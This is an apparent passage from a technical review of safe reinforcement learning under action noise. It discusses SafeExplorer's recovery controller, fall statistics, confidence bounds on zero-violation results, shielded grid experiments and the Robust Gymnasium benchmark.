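In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) trained simulated walking robots with the help of a recovery controller that had been trained beforehand. It takes over whenever the robot's height or tilt leaves a region the designer chose, and steers the robot back towards standing upright. The region grows during training, so the robot gradually has to balance by itself. The learner is a version of PPO, modified to distinguish the recovery controller's actions from the learner's.

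The noise test used HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot that runs in a vertical plane. Normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ was added to every action, including the recovery controller's, and ten agents were trained from scratch at each noise level for 8 million steps. Values after ± are standard deviations between agents.

| Noise (σ) | Reward at the end of training | Falls during training |
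|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,609 ± 1,062 | 164 ± 211 |
| 0.05 | 4,212 ± 587 | 182 ± 267 |
| 0.10 | 2,813 ± 981 | 388 ± 329 |
| 0.20 | 1,863 ± 542 | 1,659 ± 1,807 |

An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so each agent trained for at least 8,000 episodes. The averages therefore correspond to a fall in at most 2% of training episodes without noise and at most 21% at the highest noise level.

The number of falls varies so much between agents that the smaller changes in the average mean little. A fall count can't be negative, so a standard deviation above the average usually means that a few agents fell far more often than the rest. For example, nine agents with 100 falls each and one with 740 would give an average of 164 and a standard deviation of 202. With that much variation, the averages of two groups of ten agents trained in the same way would typically differ by roughly 100 falls, which is much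 more than the increase from 164 to 182.

Even the increase to 388 isn't conclusive, because a standard 95% interval for the change runs from about 40 fewer falls to 490 more. At σ = 0.20 the interval is entirely positive but wide, from about 200 to 2,800 extra falls. (These intervals are rough because the counts are so skewed.) The average number of falls rises with each increase in noise, so noise probably does cause more falls, but the estimate of how many is imprecise. The loss of reward is clearer, with an interval of roughly 800 to 2,800 points at σ = 0.10.

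It is also hard to tell what the noise disrupted. Daneshmand and colleagues attribute the collapse at σ = 0.20 to noise about as large as the recovery controller's actions, so the noise may have both destabilized the robot and kept the controller from rescuing it. Part of their learning method also uses a formula that is exact only when actions have predictable results. A run with noise on the agent's actions but not the recovery controller's would help to separate these explanations.

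The test also does not show that SafeExplorer handles noise better than ordinary PPO, because the experiments did not include retraining PPO with noise. In the same experiments, PPO without a recovery controller fell 5,505 times on average with no noise, more than three times as often as SafeExplorer at σ = 0.20, but this does not show which method deteriorates faster as noise increases.

The noise test also used a larger safe region than the paper's main experiments. With the smaller region and no noise, SafeExplorer averaged 15.3 falls, and a second batch of ten agents with the same settings averaged 33. So repeating the experiment unchanged moved the average by about 18 falls, as much as adding noise of 0.05 did. The choice of region made a much bigger difference, and a reader who compared the 388 falls under noise with the 15.3 in the main results would attribute the region's effect to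 the noise as well.

Each agent was tested only at the noise level it was trained on, so the results fill only the diagonal of the table and don't measure the effect of noise shift. Filling in the other cells would take little extra compute because the trained agents can be reused. Running all 40 agents at all four levels, for 100 episodes each, would take at most 16 million steps, compared with 320 million for the training.

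### Falls in training and falls in testing

Daneshmand and colleagues also tested their agents with the recovery controller switched off, in a separate experiment without noise. They used HalfCheetah, the four-legged Ant and a model of the Unitree Go1, a commercial robot dog.

| Robot | Average falls during training | Share of training episodes | Share of test episodes, no recovery controller |
|---|---|---|---|
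| HalfCheetah | 33 | at most 0.4% | 0% |
| Ant | 423 | at most 5.3% | 12% |
| Go1 | 911 | at most 5.7% | 39% |

The Go1 fell about seven times as often in testing as in training, although accidents usually become rarer as an agent learns, because the recovery controller that caught it during training was off in testing. Daneshmand and colleagues intend the controller to stay on permanently, and in that case the training rate is the better guide to how often the robot will fall. If the controller were removed, the training rate would be far too low an estimate. The same applies to an agent that trained behind a shield.

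A count of training falls should also include falls during any preparation, such as training the recovery controller. Without those falls, SafeExplorer had about 255 times fewer training falls than PPO on HalfCheetah, 43 times fewer on Ant and 21 times fewer on the Go1. If all the recovery controller's falls are counted against a single training run, the factors shrink to 21.3, 2.0 and 2.8. They grow again if those falls are divided among several runs that share the controller.

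### Is the violation rate good?

Whether a violation rate of 8% is good depends on the minimum unavoidable risk, β. In the six-square grid with ε = 0.1, β is 7.3% from the starting square, so 8% is close to the best any agent can do. In the slippery version of Cliff Walking, β is zero, so falling in 8% of episodes is entirely avoidable.

β also helps to catch mistakes in the test. If an agent completed 100 episodes of the six-square grid without touching the lava, the likeliest explanation would be a bug, because even a perfect agent would manage this only about once in 2,000 attempts. The tester may have forgotten to switch on the slips, or may be using a noise convention with a lower slip probability than the stated one. Fifteen clean episodes would raise no suspicion, since a perfect agent has a 32% chance of those.

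A tester who knows the transition probabilities can find an upper bound on β without solving its equation exactly. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use the fact that any set of guesses, with unsafe states set to 1, is a valid upper bound if applying the equation once doesn't raise any of them. In the six-square grid, guesses of 8% for S, 4.5% for A, 4% for B and 0.2% for C pass this check, so the true risk from S is at most 8%.

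For simulated robots, the equation is usually too large to solve. One substitute is to train an agent only to stay upright and measure how often it falls under the same noise. β can't be higher than that agent's true fall rate, though it may be lower.

A test should report task success alongside the violation rate, because the easiest way for an agent to avoid falling is to do nothing. In one of the SafeExplorer experiments, Daneshmand and colleagues kept the safe region small throughout training instead of letting it grow. The Ant then fell four times on average, compared with 866 times for the full method. But it earned a reward of 990 instead of 2,698, and the standard deviation between agents was 2, which suggests that nearly all of them had learned to stand still.

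Daneshmand and colleagues combine the two measures by counting falls until an agent first reaches a given reward and stays there, and by reporting how many agents never do. The ranking still depends on the reward chosen. At a reward of 2,400 on HalfCheetah, all ten PPO-Lagrangian agents succeeded after about one fall, while nine of the ten SafeExplorer agents succeeded after about eight. At 2,850 and above, no method had both a higher success rate and fewer falls than SafeExplorer. They therefore report results at seven different rewards for each robot, which makes it harder to pick one that favors a particular method.

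### What zero violations can show

If an agent has a true violation probability u, the chance that it gets through n independent episodes without a violation is (1 − u)^n. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the u for which

(1 − u)^n = 0.05

For more than about 20 episodes, this is close to 3/n.

| Episodes, all without a violation | The true rate could still be |
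|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 45 | 6.4% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

(The two-sided interval in the robust-shielding calculation needed 368 clean tries to get below 1%. A tester who only wants to rule out rates that are too high can use the one-sided version, which needs 299.)

A tester who wants to show that the violation rate is below 1% should plan for at least 299 episodes, which is enough only if no violations occur. The test needs 473 episodes to allow for one violation and 628 to allow for two. The tester has to choose the number in advance, because adding episodes after each violation until the result looks good will pass too many unsafe agents.

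Fifteen episodes are enough to test only very loose limits. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used 15 per evaluation in their tests of robust shields. With that many, three or fewer violations would be good evidence that an agent meets a 50% limit. But one of the colour-bomb tests had a 1% limit, and even 45 episodes without a violation, across all three seeds, would not rule out a true violation rate of 6.4%. An agent with a true rate of 5%, five times the limit, has a 46% chance of completing a 15-episode evaluation without a violation.

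The number of agents matters as well as the number of episodes. Where all 25 of Massiani and colleagues' pendulum agents had a perfect record, their 2,500 episodes together suggest an average failure rate of about 0.1% or less. But those episodes come from only 25 training runs. Even if all 25 produced a good agent, up to 11% of future runs could produce a bad one. That limit would be 26% after ten clean runs and 63% after three. The share of bad runs matters more than the average failure rate to a designer who plans to train one agent and deploy it.

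The SafeExplorer tests contain a similar case. Daneshmand and colleagues ran each of ten final Ant policies for 20 episodes without the recovery controller, and six of the ten never left the safe region. Any one of the six could still leave it in 14% of episodes. (They call the share of time outside this region β, which is unrelated to the minimum unavoidable risk.)

### A zero that the environment guarantees

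*Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) reports a violation probability of exactly zero in a grid with frequent slips. The grid is 5×5, with the start in the middle of the left side, the goal in the middle of the right side, and a column of three hazards between them. The agent has to pass through the one-square gap above or below the column.

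Two controllers act together. One picks a direction, and the other picks a mode (Normal or Shield) that changes how the environment carries out the move.

| Result of a move | Normal | Shield |
|---|---|---|
| Intended direction | 70% | 60% |
| To the left of it | 10% | 12% |
| To the right of it | 10% | 12% |
| Opposite direction | 5% | 6% |
| Stays put | 5% | 10% |

The slip probability is 0.3 in Normal mode and 0.4 in Shield mode. In Shield mode, though, the environment cancels any move that would enter a hazard, whether intended or a slip, and leaves the agent where it is. The agent therefore can't commit a violation in Shield mode, however often it slips.

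β is therefore zero everywhere in this grid, at any noise level, and a fixed rule of always choosing Shield would also have a perfect record. In this respect the grid resembles Ilhan and colleagues' world with pits, where the environment cancels dangerous slips. Without Shield, the task is much harder. Each time the agent entered the gap beside the hazards, it would have at least a 12% chance of slipping into one before it got out, even if it always chose the best direction.

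The zero violation rate still shows that Lin and colleagues' method learned to leave the protection on where it was needed. Two competing methods had the same modes to choose from but often didn't learn this, and Lin and colleagues report high violation rates for both. But the result doesn't show that their agent can keep its distance from hazards when noise changes its moves. A version of the grid in which Shield blocked only intended moves into a hazard, and let slips through, would test that.

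In the second environment, a simulated car must drive around a row of hazards. This environment also has a Shield mode, which rejects dangerous targets and follows safe waypoints instead, so zero violations are again possible by design.

Lin and colleagues calculated the violation probability of each final policy from the transition probabilities, over at most 60 decisions, instead of estimating it from sampled test episodes. This method is better where the model is small enough. The zero is therefore exact for the policies they tested, and the remaining statistical uncertainty is about whether other training runs would also produce safe policies. They trained 100 agents with different seeds. If all 100 final policies have a risk of exactly zero, up to 3% of further training runs could still end with an unsafe one.

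The figure covers only the final policies with exploration switched off. In training, the second controller picked a mode at random on 10% of steps, so it chose Normal at least 5% of the time, even next to a hazard. Some violations were almost certain over 150,000 training steps, but Lin and colleagues don't count them. They state that their safety guarantee doesn't cover exploratory training or policies learned from a limited amount of it. The test used the same noise as training, so the experiment doesn't cover a change in noise between training and testing.

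### A shared set of tests

In most of these experiments, the researchers built or modified their own environment, so the results are hard to compare. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers a shared set of more than 60 tasks with adjustable disturbances. The tasks range from simulated walkers to robot arms and hands. Nine of them, the Safety MuJoCo tasks, add safety requirements such as a speed limit or not falling over.

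A component called the action-disruptor takes the agent's intended action and passes a changed one to the environment. It can add random noise, drawn from a normal distribution or a fixed range, or let an adversary choose the change. Other components disturb what the agent observes, the reward it receives, or the environment itself, for instance by altering gravity or the length of a robot's body. Some tasks don't support every kind of disturbance.

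The tester can also choose how often the disturbance acts, such as on every step, once per episode or at varying intervals. This could help the tester cover noise that comes in bursts, which tests with independent slips leave out.

In Gu and colleagues' design, the agent receives the next state and the reward but not the executed action. A learner therefore records the action it chose, which lets Q-learning take slips into account.

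Standard, robust, safe and multi-agent learning methods all showed significant weaknesses when tested on a selection of the tasks. They often fell short on the harder tasks, even when only one part of the process was disturbed.

The framework's main objective is expected reward under disturbance, so a tester who cares about accidents has to count violations separately and work out what violation rate is achievable for each task. The tools make it easy to set different noise levels for training and testing, but the tester still has to choose the levels and run enough episodes.

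One of the adversaries is a language model. Given a description of the task, the current state and the reward, it generates a disturbance for the agent, such as a false state. The agent under test is an ordinary reinforcement learner.

None of the 2026 experiments compared here replaces the actions a language-model agent chooses. The whisky-and-gold tests come closest, but it is unclear how much the drink randomized the models' moves. A test that did replace the agent's actions would need a new definition of a slip. An agent on a grid can slip in only three wrong directions, but if an agent writes commands, almost any other command could be executed instead. The danger would then depend on which replacements the tester allowed.

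### The designs side by side

The table compares six experiments that measured violations under action noise. Only Massiani and colleagues tested their agents with more noise than in training. They trained without noise, so their results fill one row of the grid of training and test noise. The other five experiments are on the diagonal, where training and test noise are equal. "Same" means the noise stayed at its training level, and "no separate test" means the safety figures come from training.

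| Study | Noise | Training level | Test level | Episodes behind the safety figures | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, shield with known probabilities | Slips in all other directions | ε = 0.04 or 0.1 | No separate test | 25,000 to 200,000 training steps | 10 |
| Mitta and colleagues | Slips, including staying put | ε = 0.04 | No separate test | 500 or 1,500 in training | 10 |
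| Massiani and colleagues | Uniform noise on torques | None | Up to the largest torque | 100 per agent and noise level | 25 |
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, robust shield | Slips to any other action | ε = 0.1 | Same | 15 per evaluation | 3 |
| Daneshmand and colleagues | Normally distributed noise on all actions | σ = 0 to 0.20 | No separate test | At least 8,000 in training | 10 |
| Lin and colleagues, grid | Slips, mostly sideways | ε = 0.3 or 0.4, depending on mode | Same | None (calculated from the model) | 100 |
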